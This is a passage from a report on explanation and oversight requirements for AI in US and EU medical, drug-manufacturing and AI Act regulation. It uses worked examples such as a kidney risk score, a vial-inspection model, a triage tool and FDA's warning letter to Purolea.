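Most systems in the earlier trials are devices under the condition on images and signals. This includes chest X-ray models and classifiers of skin photographs, however good their explanations are. Software that advises patients is also a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. Explanations therefore affect legal status mainly for software that works from health records.

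Even there, the type of data can determine whether software meets the four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's guidance on interpreting them, treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern. It also treats five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor as a pattern, but not daily blood results for a hospital patient.

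Under the review condition, the explanation a program provides can determine whether it is legally a device, as two examples in the guidance show. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program, which gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, is not a device. The depression program works in much the same way but does neither of these things, so it is a device.

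The condition concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, so the cancer program is still not a device if she never opens the study reports. The law thus assumes that professionals who can check the basis of a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. That is doubtful, given the evidence that people often follow explained advice even when it is wrong.

### What the developer should disclose

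FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the user four kinds of information:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
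- relevant facts about the patient in hand, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

The description of the data should let a doctor judge whether the people represented resemble her own patients and whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate. The guidance also says that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help the doctor. These recommendations apply to proprietary and complex software too, but they are not binding, so a developer may enable independent review in another way.

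The guidance does not recommend that developers test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The closest it comes is an example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and other records. The software fails the review condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about its development and validation data, and does not show the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A developer could respond to the last objection by listing variables, but the guidance does not explain how to establish that the list is right.

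FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their product meets the review condition. Such a test would be informative only if it included wrong recommendations.

### Time pressure and single recommendations

FDA defines automation bias to include errors of both commission and omission. The agency says the bias increases in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review condition, whatever the software discloses.

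A sepsis alarm is a device for this reason. So is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of a patient's deterioration, much like the Australian intensive-care prototype. The status of software that makes longer forecasts is less clear. In its examples, FDA intends to regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, but is lenient towards software that predicts death within 90 days of a lung transplant. The law firm Covington points out that the guidance never defines "time-critical", so a developer whose software predicts an event next week has to guess whether the term applies.

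Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, criticises FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. This is a fair criticism of the guidance, but later medical evidence, such as the 2017 prescribing experiment, supports the concern.

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version on 6 January 2026, then reissued it on 29 January. The 6 January version moved the exclusion of time-critical software from the recommendation condition to the review condition. The reissued version deletes a reference to time-critical decisions on two pages, which FDA calls a minor correction to match that change.

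| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails, but FDA does not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk scores | Ruled out | FDA does not enforce device rules for several examples |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation condition | Fail the review condition |
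| Information about a patient | What professionals commonly discuss | Also other relevant information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Disclosure to the user | Detailed | Similar, with the most useful information first and less risk of overload |

The main practical change is that FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is appropriate. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under the 2022 version, a developer seemed to need a list of options even when only one made sense. Cooley describes single-recommendation software as eligible for non-device status, but Covington explains more precisely that FDA has kept its reading of the law and chosen not to enforce it in these cases. The guidance does not explain how to decide that only one option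 is appropriate.

There was little evidence that requiring several options would protect doctors from bad advice, and the ranked list did badly in the 2026 radiology trial. A list helps only if it makes the doctor consider the alternatives.

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because most of the earlier policy remains. FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. According to an article in The National Law Review, FDA had defended some of the old positions only a year earlier, when it rejected an industry petition to withdraw the 2022 guidance.

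The new version names "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might summarise for users, although Covington also describes it as silent on AI. It does not explain how a neural network or a medical chatbot could satisfy the review condition.

### A guideline matcher and a neural risk score

Two invented products for patients with kidney disease show what is at stake. Neither uses images or continuous monitoring, and neither supports urgent decisions.

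The guideline matcher reads the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and current drugs, and lists the treatments that a named guideline recommends. Beside each treatment, it shows the rule (for example, "high blood pressure and albumin in the urine"), the values that satisfied it, and a link to the relevant page. For one patient, it also warns that the record has no recent potassium result, which the doctor needs before prescribing one of the drugs.

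The neural risk score uses 60 items from the record to estimate the chance that a patient will need dialysis within two years. For the same patient it gives 31%, compared with an average of 12%. A SHAP chart divides the 19-point difference among the inputs: 9 points for albumin, 6 for reduced kidney function, 3 for age and 1 for the other 57 inputs together. The labelling describes the training data and the model's performance at four hospitals.

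| What the doctor can review | Guideline matcher | Neural risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The values used, against the record | The values used, if the software lists all 60 |
| Validation | The studies behind the guideline, and any tests of the matching software | The developer's summary of the data and results |
| Reasoning for this patient | The complete rule | A summary in the form of feature scores |
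| Can she work out the result herself? | Yes | No |

With the matcher, the doctor can find several kinds of error. The software may have taken a note about the patient's mother as a diagnosis of the patient, or applied an old version of the guideline. The guideline may be wrong for her patient, but she can at least see what it assumes. The matcher closely resembles a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, which is one of FDA's examples of software that is not a device.

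The SHAP chart is useful for some checks. If someone typed an albumin value of 2,400 instead of 240, the doctor may notice the mistake because the bar for albumin is large. But if the value is right, she cannot check whether it should add nine points rather than two. The single point for the other 57 inputs may also be the sum of larger effects, with some inputs adding 11 points and others removing 10.

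It is uncertain whether the neural score would meet the review condition. Its developer could argue that the product discloses the inputs, details of the data and the key variables, which is everything the mammogram example lacked. Giving a number does not rule the product out, since FDA's tolerated examples include a cardiovascular risk score. FDA could answer that a doctor who sees feature scores still cannot follow how the model applied its logic to the patient. The second reading fits the purpose of the condition better, because a doctor who cannot reconstruct the result has to rely largely on the software.

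If FDA accepted the chart, the score would avoid device oversight partly because of an explanation that doesn't show whether 31% is right. If FDA rejected it, the developer would have to meet the requirements for devices. For an opaque model, rejection may protect patients better, provided the agency asks for good evidence of performance.

### Must a doctor see the grounds?

The review condition rests on an argument about responsibility. A doctor must be able to defend her decision to the patient, to colleagues and sometimes to a court. If she cannot see the reasons for a recommendation, she can only say that the computer made it. She also cannot notice when reasons that hold for most patients do not apply to the patient she is treating.

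The philosopher Alex John London rejected this demand in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that both drugs worked justified their use. London argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it.

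A heart drug trial from the late 1980s supports him. Doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The explanation was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But the trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs were more likely to die than those who took a placebo.

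Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a related view, called computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm reliably gives correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, tests of whether small changes alter the output much, expert knowledge, and the algorithm's past successes and failures, none of which requires seeing inside the model. They do not conclude that the doctor should simply act on the result. A reliable forecast that a frail patient will need dialysis does not settle whether the patient would want it, so the doctor still has to discuss that with the patient.

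Defenders of explanation can reply that predictive models differ from drugs in two ways. Randomised trials can show that a drug improves patients' outcomes, whereas developers often test a model only against old records. A model may also depend on local habits of testing and record-keeping, while a tablet has the same contents in every hospital. Those who agree with London can accept both points and ask for better tests. Researchers did not need explanations to measure how much worse the COVID-19 networks performed at new hospitals.

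The reliabilist's view is harder to defend for individual patients. Suppose a tool gives the right advice about referral for 900 of 1,000 patients. It is right for 870 of the 950 who have their own kidneys, but for only 30 of the 50 who have a transplant. The overall figure of 90% is correct, but it would mislead a doctor whose patient has a transplant, because the tool is right for only 60% of that group. Testing each group separately would expose the problem, but developers cannot test every group, and a doctor may know something about her patient that is not in any record.

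A list of inputs would help here. If transplants are not on it, the doctor knows that the recommendation doesn't account for something important. She doesn't need an explanation of the model's reasoning to see this, and she might miss it in a SHAP chart that showed only the most important inputs. The example supports FDA's request for disclosure of inputs more than it supports feature scores.

The two sides also disagree about what being responsible for a decision involves. Doctors order laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not describe. They are responsible for choosing a suitable test and knowing its error rate, and a reliabilist can hold a doctor who uses AI to the same standard. But a test result is usually one finding that the doctor weighs with others, while a treatment recommendation already combines the findings. If the doctor cannot see how they were combined, she has less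 left to judge.

A post-hoc explanation may not restore that judgement. If it lists the wrong factors, the doctor will defend her decision with reasons that had nothing to do with the recommendation. The guideline matcher avoids this problem because it displays the rule it applied. The responsibility argument is therefore a good reason to prefer readable software where it performs well. It is also a reason to disclose the inputs and limits of an opaque score, but it doesn't establish that adding a chart is enough.

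### Verification in place of explanation

The February 2026 position paper by Afroogh and colleagues takes the reliabilist side further. They distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and outputs that people can verify. They argue that explanations are mainly meant to build trust, but users need grounds for reliance.

Their alternative centres on verification. Qualified experts would follow set protocols to test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and scientific communities would certify systems based on the results. Nobody would have to claim to know why a system gave a particular output. They also call for research on what counts as knowledge gained from AI, and for systems adapted to particular groups of users. Researchers would continue to study models' inner workings, but would not claim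 that this explains the outside world.

One way to verify the dialysis score is to record its predictions and compare them with what happens to patients over the next two years. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of about 30%, roughly 60 should need dialysis. If 90 do, the score underestimates the risk for such patients, which a SHAP chart could not have shown.

The example also shows the method's limits. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model. As with the copper plant's forecasts, acting on the predictions may have prevented some of the predicted cases. Certification would apply to the system as a whole, so a doctor with an unusual patient would still need to know whether the tests covered similar patients. The paper argues for a change of direction but does not test whether certified systems lead to better care than explained ones.

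Under US device law, a developer can either let the clinician review the basis of each recommendation or accept device status and satisfy FDA. Even under the first option, FDA wants clinicians to see validation results as well as the logic of a recommendation.

### The disclosure rule for health-record software

Another federal rule required information about predictive tools but not an explanation of each output. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software. The programme is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to Medicare payments. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians said they had certified software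 in 2024.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how it performed in validation and how the developer will monitor it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The requirement suited the reliabilist well, since most of the attributes help a reader judge whether the tool works and for whom.

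ONC has withdrawn the disclosure requirement. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, so the requirement formally stands until then. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 ONC had proposed, but it removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

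According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, one of ONC's reasons for the change was that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. When ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement.

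Low use by clinicians is good evidence that the disclosures seldom affected bedside decisions, but weaker evidence that they were useless. A doctor with a patient waiting has little reason to read about a model's training data, while the committee that chooses a hospital's software does have reason to. If a committee member discovers that the developer never tested a sepsis model on children, the hospital can keep the model off the children's ward without the doctors there having to read the disclosures.

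Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. Meanwhile, a hospital that wants validation results for the dialysis score can require them in its contract. The developer also has a reason to publish them if it wants the score to stay outside device regulation, because FDA's guidance still recommends disclosing much of the same information.

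## Drug manufacturing: a draft European rule and an American warning letter

In draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), European regulators have proposed using explanations while a drug manufacturer is still testing its model. FDA's device guidance concerns a later stage, and covers what a doctor can review when she receives a recommendation. The EU guide sets out how companies should make, test and document medicines. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that companies exporting medicines to the EU have to meet it wherever their factories are. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft annex from 7 July to 7 October 2025.

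PIC/S's six-page draft, *Annex 22*, covers models that learn from data and are used in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, meaning that they do not keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", but companies may use them for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

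Determinism makes test results easier to rely on, because a model that rejected an image during testing will reject the same image in production. It does not make the model accurate, since a model that wrongly accepts an image of a cracked vial will accept that image every time.

### What the draft would have companies record

The draft has two clauses on explainability. While a company tests a critical model, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to each classification or decision, such as a rejection. Where applicable, the company should use SHAP, LIME or heatmaps to highlight the main factors. Before approving the test results, the company should review these features as thoroughly as the risk warrants, to ensure that the model decides on "relevant and appropriate features".

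The section on confidence also starts with testing, and other clauses cover the periods before and after it.

| What to record or review | When | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, including rare inputs and known limitations | Before acceptance testing | An expert in the manufacturing process |
| Minimum acceptable performance | Before acceptance testing | An expert in the manufacturing process |
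| Features that contributed to each decision | During testing | The system records them |
| Review of those features | Before approval of the test results | Not specified |
| Confidence score for each prediction | During testing, where applicable | The system records it |
| Performance, and whether inputs still resemble the test data | Regularly during use | Not specified |

The company using the model must have this documentation and review it, even if a supplier built and tested the model. The draft does not specify who should judge the features, though it calls for close cooperation between process experts, quality staff and data scientists. The choice matters because judging the features requires knowing both what a crack in a vial looks like and what a SHAP score measures, and a process expert or data scientist working alone may know only one of these.

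None of these clauses requires the company to show an operator the reason for a decision. The section on operation covers changes to the model, monitoring and human review, but does not mention feature attribution. A company could still give operators heatmaps, which helped the workers in the Siemens factory.

Reviewers at the test stage can learn more from attribution than an operator can. They know the correct answer for every test image, so a persuasive heatmap cannot mislead them about whether a vial is cracked. Like developers debugging a model, they can look for patterns across many maps. If they find a fault, the company can correct it before the model inspects any product, whereas an operator who notices something odd may correct only one decision.

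### A vial-inspection model that responds to glare

Suppose a company trains a model to reject cracked glass vials of an injectable drug. It tests the model on 400 cracked vials and 4,000 intact ones. The model rejects 392 of the cracked vials and 40 of the intact ones, which meets the company's criteria.

The reviewers then look at the heatmaps. In 300 of the 392 correct rejections, the hottest area is a patch of glare on the shoulder of the vial, well away from the crack. When the reviewers ask where the pictures came from, they learn that cracks are rare, so staff had collected cracked vials for a year and photographed them on a laboratory bench, where a lamp produced the glare. The pictures of intact vials came from the production line, so the model has mostly learned to recognise pictures taken on the bench.

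The draft has strict rules to keep test data separate from training data, but they would not have prevented this. Even if the company used different vials for training and testing and kept the developers away from the test pictures, both sets would still show the same lamp.

The heatmaps suggest that the model relies on the lamp, but they do not prove it. A crack can also reflect light, so a bright patch may be a real sign of damage. The company can check by photographing the same 400 cracked vials on the production line. If the model detects only 100 of them there, it was relying on the lamp. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed their suspicion about X-ray side markers in a similar way.

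Testing on pictures from the production line would have exposed the fault without any heatmaps, and the draft calls for test data that represent the full range of intended use. Attribution is most valuable when the test data are unrepresentative and nobody has noticed.

A review of heatmaps can also miss serious faults. Suppose the model also looks for particles in the liquid and has learned to detect bright specks at the bottom of the vial. If every particle in the test is glass, the heatmaps will mark each one correctly, and the reviewers will approve the model. In production, it may then pass vials containing dark fragments of the rubber stopper. The heatmaps showed where the model detected particles, but not that it was responding to their brightness.

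Reviewers can easily miss rare faults if they examine only a sample. If glare drives 1% of rejections, a random sample of 50 rejection heatmaps has about a 61% chance of including no glare-driven cases (0.99⁵⁰). With 300 heatmaps, the chance falls to about 5%. Under the draft, companies set the size of the review based on their own assessment of risk. The draft also doesn't require them to check that the attribution method is faithful to the model, although SHAP, LIME and heatmaps can all mislead.

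Other problems arise only after the test. A lamp on the production line may fade or move, creating glare that appeared in none of the test pictures. The draft calls for regular performance monitoring and gives a change in lighting as an example of what to look for.

A model can pass a review of its features and still fail in use. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile",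 it gave a low or medium rating, even to some deviations that should have been high risk.

If the company had reviewed the tool's features at the first site, "sterile" would probably have seemed an excellent reason for a high rating. An explanation for each rating at the packaging site might have mentioned that the word was missing, but a reviewer reading one report at a time could easily have accepted that too. Comparing results by site exposed the problem. The draft calls for this kind of testing where it applies, with separate subgroups for sites, equipment or types of defect. Bhandari's client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

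### Confidence scores and the "undecided" outcome

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, for example 0.97 for "sound". A company can set a threshold below which the model gives no answer. The draft recommends an appropriate threshold and asks the company to consider having the model report "undecided" when the score is very low. A person can then inspect the vial.

Suppose the model would misclassify 60 of 10,000 vials without the threshold. With it, the model marks 300 vials as undecided, including 40 of the 60 it would have got wrong. An inspector examines all 300. She gets 36 of the 40 right but misclassifies 13 of the other 260, which the model would have classified correctly. Total errors fall from 60 to 37, made up of the model's 20 confident errors and the inspector's 17.

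An undecided outcome has two advantages over showing reasons as a defence against wrong outputs. An explanation may persuade the inspector to accept the model's recommendation, whereas an undecided outcome gives her none to follow, provided that the screen does not reveal which way the model was leaning. An undecided outcome can also alert her to vials that the model would otherwise have passed, which reasons shown only with rejections cannot do.

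A confidence threshold catches errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The model that learned to recognise glare may give a cracked vial without glare a score of 0.99 for "sound", so no practical threshold would send that vial to the inspector. Reviewing heatmaps during testing might expose this fault. The threshold is better suited to borderline cases, such as a hairline scratch that could be a crack, where a heatmap of the scratch would help little in deciding which it is.

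Logging confidence scores during testing lets the company compare them with the correct answers, much as a hospital could compare the dialysis score with what happens to its patients. If only 700 of 1,000 answers with a score of about 0.9 are right, the model is overconfident, and a company that set its threshold assuming 0.9 meant 90% correct will accept more wrong answers than it expects. The draft requires the log but does not explicitly require this comparison.

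### Less testing in exchange for more human review

The draft lets a company test a model less when a person makes the final decision with the model's help. A company that does so must describe the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and performance "like any other manual process". If the process is critical and the model has been lightly tested, a person may have to review every output.

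Bhandari considers the human part of this trade harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The clinical trials support his concern. A reviewer who usually accepts correct outputs will look reliable for months, even if she would also accept wrong ones. To measure her performance, the company would have to include known errors among the outputs she checks. Drapeau recommends such tests for people who review AI-written documents, who would have to find an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

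A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process. Without that figure, a company cannot show that it meets the requirement.

### The dispute over language models

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a meeting with industry on 4 February (EMA, 2026). Trade associations at the meeting asked for more flexibility, including the possible use of language models in critical applications under a "robust risk-based framework". The regulators took no position but agreed to pass the request to the people revising the draft.

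EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert views on controls for such models. EMA acknowledges in *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. It asked the experts how reliably technical safeguards can prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and how much human oversight would still be necessary. It also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

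The workshop's first day was open, and the second was for the drafting group only. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from an industry or professional association for each of the six topics, though EMA had also invited academics and regulators. The agenda does not give the speakers' positions. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report.

The main argument against the exclusion is that variable output need not make a process unsafe. Drapeau notes that drug companies already validate biological assays whose results vary, and rely on people who may reach different conclusions from the same information on different days. The companies control this variation by measuring it, setting limits and checking that staff are competent.

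He is right that variation alone is a weak reason for a ban. Suppose a language model misclassifies 2% of deviation reports, different ones each time, while a deterministic classifier always misclassifies the same 5%. Repeated tests can measure the language model's error rate. The classifier's mistakes are easier to reproduce and perhaps easier to correct, but that may not make up for there being more of them.

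However, Drapeau also identifies four of the draft's controls that are difficult to apply to a language model:

- Independent test data: a company that did not train the model usually cannot show that its test cases, or documents much like them, were absent from the training data.
- Explainability: a language model asked for its reasons produces more text, which may not describe what led to the answer.
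- Confidence: the probability that a model assigns to its next word is not the probability that the statement is true.
- Change control: a supplier that hosts the model may alter it without the manufacturer being able to tell.

These difficulties are a stronger reason for caution than variation is. A company could reduce some of them by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and testing it on cases written after its training ended. Neither step would make the model's explanations of its reasoning faithful. A company would therefore need good evidence of a language model's performance before using it for critical work, and the model's explanations could not replace that evidence.

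Drapeau proposes assessing each person on a specific task with a specific version of a system, and repeating the assessment whenever the person, task or version changes. He compares this to the trial runs in which a sterile-drug factory tests its staff, equipment and procedure together by filling containers with a nutrient liquid instead of the product. The approach would measure whether reviewers catch a model's errors, which a test of the model alone cannot do, but it would be expensive if a supplier updated the model every few weeks.

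The exclusion was still in the published draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari described its status. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. In February, EMA expected publication by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put it in early 2027.

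### The warning letter to Purolea

FDA has already warned a manufacturer that relied on AI without checking its output. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected its factory in October 2025 and sent the warning letter on 2 April 2026. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

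The violations in FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) go far beyond AI. The investigator saw insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit, the staff responsible for approving or rejecting products and procedures, had not ensured that anyone reviewed production records before release.

Purolea had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. FDA told the owner that she had to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules, and that failing to do so was a violation. The company had also sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because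 the AI agent "never told" her.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. FDA asked it to account for products still on the market and to notify the agency before resuming production. If it resumes and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA also advised it to hire a qualified consultant and have the whole operation audited. The letter contains no request for explanations from the AI.

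Explanations would have done little about the main failure, which was that Purolea had not reviewed the agent's documents. If the agent had given a reason and a source for each specification, a qualified reviewer could have checked the documents faster. But more persuasive documents might also have made a review seem less necessary.

A reason for each line also would not have revealed that process validation was missing, because an explanation of what a document contains need not cover what the document omits. Citations might have helped by chance, if the agent had cited the federal regulation on production procedures and the owner had opened it and noticed the requirement. A person who knew the regulations, or a checklist drawn up independently of the AI, would have been a much more dependable safeguard.

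FDA's demand doesn't specify how thorough a review must be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, as saying that an expert must review and clear the output before anyone acts on it. The article argues that companies would have more reason to adopt AI if a well-validated tool needed less review. Without clear guidance, quality staff who may be held responsible for a mistake have little incentive to check less. The European draft lets the amount of human review depend partly on how well the company has tested the model, but doesn't make clear whether drafting a specification for a person to approve counts as a critical use. If it does, a European manufacturer could not use a language model for that work, even with the review that FDA demanded of Purolea.

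## The EU AI Act and the international explainability standard

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to nearly every industry, including medicine, manufacturing and energy. Its most demanding rules concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under an EU product law listed in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices do. The second is that its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage, the safety of the electricity supply and the screening of job applicants.

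Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it at work. If a hospital buys a triage tool, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### Who owes what to whom

Under *Article 13*, as published in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the conditions that may make it less accurate. When appropriate, the instructions give its performance for particular groups of people. Where applicable, they also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

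*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override a recommendation, and stop the system safely. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out.

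Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on AI output. The right applies when the system is listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in reaching the decision and the main elements of the decision.

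| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Provider | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Deployer |
| Who benefits | Deployer | People who oversee the system | Person affected by a decision |
| When it matters | Before and during use | During use | After a decision, on request |
| Triage tool | Applies | Applies | Applies if the decision meets the conditions |
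| Safety component in a power grid | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

Meeting one of these duties does not meet the others. A nurse may fully understand a triage score but have no way to change it. Even with excellent instructions from the provider, a hospital may be unable to tell a patient why he waited five hours.

### What the Act leaves open

None of the three articles names an explanation method, whereas the draft European rule on drug manufacturing names SHAP, LIME and heatmaps. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods available", but only as an example of what overseers might take into account. The Act sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be to the model.

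The wording of Article 13 leaves it unclear whether a system has to explain its outputs at all. The article lists information that helps "to explain" an output separately from information that enables deployers "to interpret" it, and both items include the words "where applicable". A doctor can interpret the 31% kidney risk score from the discussion of US law if she knows that about 31 of every 100 patients with that score go on to need dialysis, even if she has no idea why this patient received it. The provider of an opaque but well-tested model could argue that this is enough. A critic could answer that Article 13 also requires the system's operation to be sufficiently transparent, and that a number with an error rate reveals little about how the system operates. The US test is more specific: whether a clinician can review the basis of the recommendation.

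Faithfulness might still matter because the instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Suppose the instructions for a bearing alarm describe its SHAP chart as a list of the sensors the model used, but the chart assigns credit to a temperature sensor that the model does not use. The instructions are then arguably incorrect. The provider could fix this by changing how the chart is calculated or by claiming less for it in the instructions, and either would help the engineer.

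### A triage tool

A triage tool might read an arriving patient's age, symptoms and vital signs and propose one of five urgency levels before a nurse sets the level. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the law's text, a provider can claim that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles people. The triage tool probably does, because it evaluates a person's health from personal data.

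Under Article 13, the hospital should learn what each level means, how accurate the tool is, and when it does worse. Under Article 14, the nurse must be able to choose a different level.

Now suppose the tool proposes level 4 for a man with stomach pain, the nurse accepts it, and his appendix bursts while he waits. If he asks for an explanation, the hospital might reply that the tool proposed level 4, that the nurse agreed after examining him, and that his normal temperature and low pain score counted most. This reply describes the hospital's decision. A SHAP chart, even a faithful one, would show only how the tool arrived at its proposal, not whether the nurse had examined him or had simply clicked "accept".

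The hospital might also deny that he has a right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, but recital 171, in the Act's preamble, describes decisions "based mainly upon" it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* shows. The hospital could argue that the nurse relied mainly on her own judgement. The patient's record may not show whether she did, because a nurse who reached level 4 independently leaves the same entry as one who followed the tool without thinking. The hospital would have some evidence if the software recorded her own choice before showing the tool's proposal.

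*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the man would need to know which facts could have placed him at level 2, so that he could point out, for example, that he had taken a drug that lowers fever. A hospital could read "main elements of the decision" more narrowly and list only what the nurse considered.

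### A safety component in a power grid

Suppose software monitors a large power transformer's load and temperature, and warns the control room to disconnect it before it catches fire. Point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure, covers this software. The grid company is entitled to the instructions that Article 13 requires, and its operators must be able to override the warning.

Article 86, however, expressly excludes systems listed under point 2. If an operator follows a false warning and cuts power to a district, a resident whose breathing equipment fails cannot use Article 86 to find out what part the software played. Another law might give her that right. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it, so a job applicant rejected by the same company with the help of screening software can still ask for an explanation.

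Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out many of the medical systems in the earlier trials. A chest X-ray model, for example, is normally high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, and reading X-rays is not on the Annex III list. A patient whose cancer such a model missed would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article, although the hospital would still be entitled to information from the provider.

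### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties before most of them had started to apply. The earlier dates below come from *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes.

| Type of system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as triage and grid safety | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
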